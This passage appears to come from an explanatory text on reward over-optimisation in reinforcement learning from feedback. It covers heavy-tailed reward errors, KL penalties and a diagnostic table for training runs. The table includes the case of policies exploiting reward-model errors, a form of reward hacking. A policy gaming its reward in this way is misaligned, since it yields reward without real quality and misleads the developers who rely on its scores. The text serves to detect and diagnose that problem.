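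The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. On ordinary responses, the 7-billion-parameter model's rewards were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-reward token sequences found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. Using the best such sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A reward limited to 0 or 1 rules out this failure.

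But ordinary over-optimisation can still happen when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They think real errors are probably not independent of quality, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured suggests the same.

### Diagnosing a training run

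A developer should therefore read total KL together with reward, held-out quality and entropy. Held-out quality is scored on new prompts by people, tests or a judge that played no part in training. The patterns below are rules of thumb, and more than one may occur in the same run.

| Total KL | Reward | Held-out quality | Entropy | Likely cause | Check that separates it from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
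| Rises | Rises | Rises, then falls | Often falls | Reward over-optimisation | Collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. The reward model predicts them much less well than its original test data |
| Rises | Rises | Rises on the new task, falls on old ones | Varies | Forgetting | Retest old tasks with free-form answers. If the scores recover, the policy changed its answer format and kept the ability |
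| Rises steadily | Flat | Flat or falls | Flat or rises | Drift unrelated to reward | Compare total KL with the sum of single-update KLs. A ratio near 1 suggests sampling noise; a large ratio suggests a consistent error in the loss |
| Jumps within a few updates | Falls | Falls | Jumps | Oversized updates, or a mismatch between generating and training software | Compare both programs' probabilities before any update, then measure the KL of each update |
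| Rises, then levels off | Levels off | One answer improves, but the best of many gets worse | Falls towards zero | Loss of variety | Count the distinct correct solutions among many samples per prompt |
| Stays low | Rises sharply | Flat | Flat | A few responses exploit extreme reward errors | Recompute the average without the top 1% of rewards and read those responses |
| Rises, then falls | Rises | Rises | Varies | Temporary overshoot | Continue for several evaluations and see whether quality holds |
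| Rises to a high level | Rises | Rises on new and old tasks | Stable | Useful learning | Confirm the gain on problems written after training, with old tasks tested separately |
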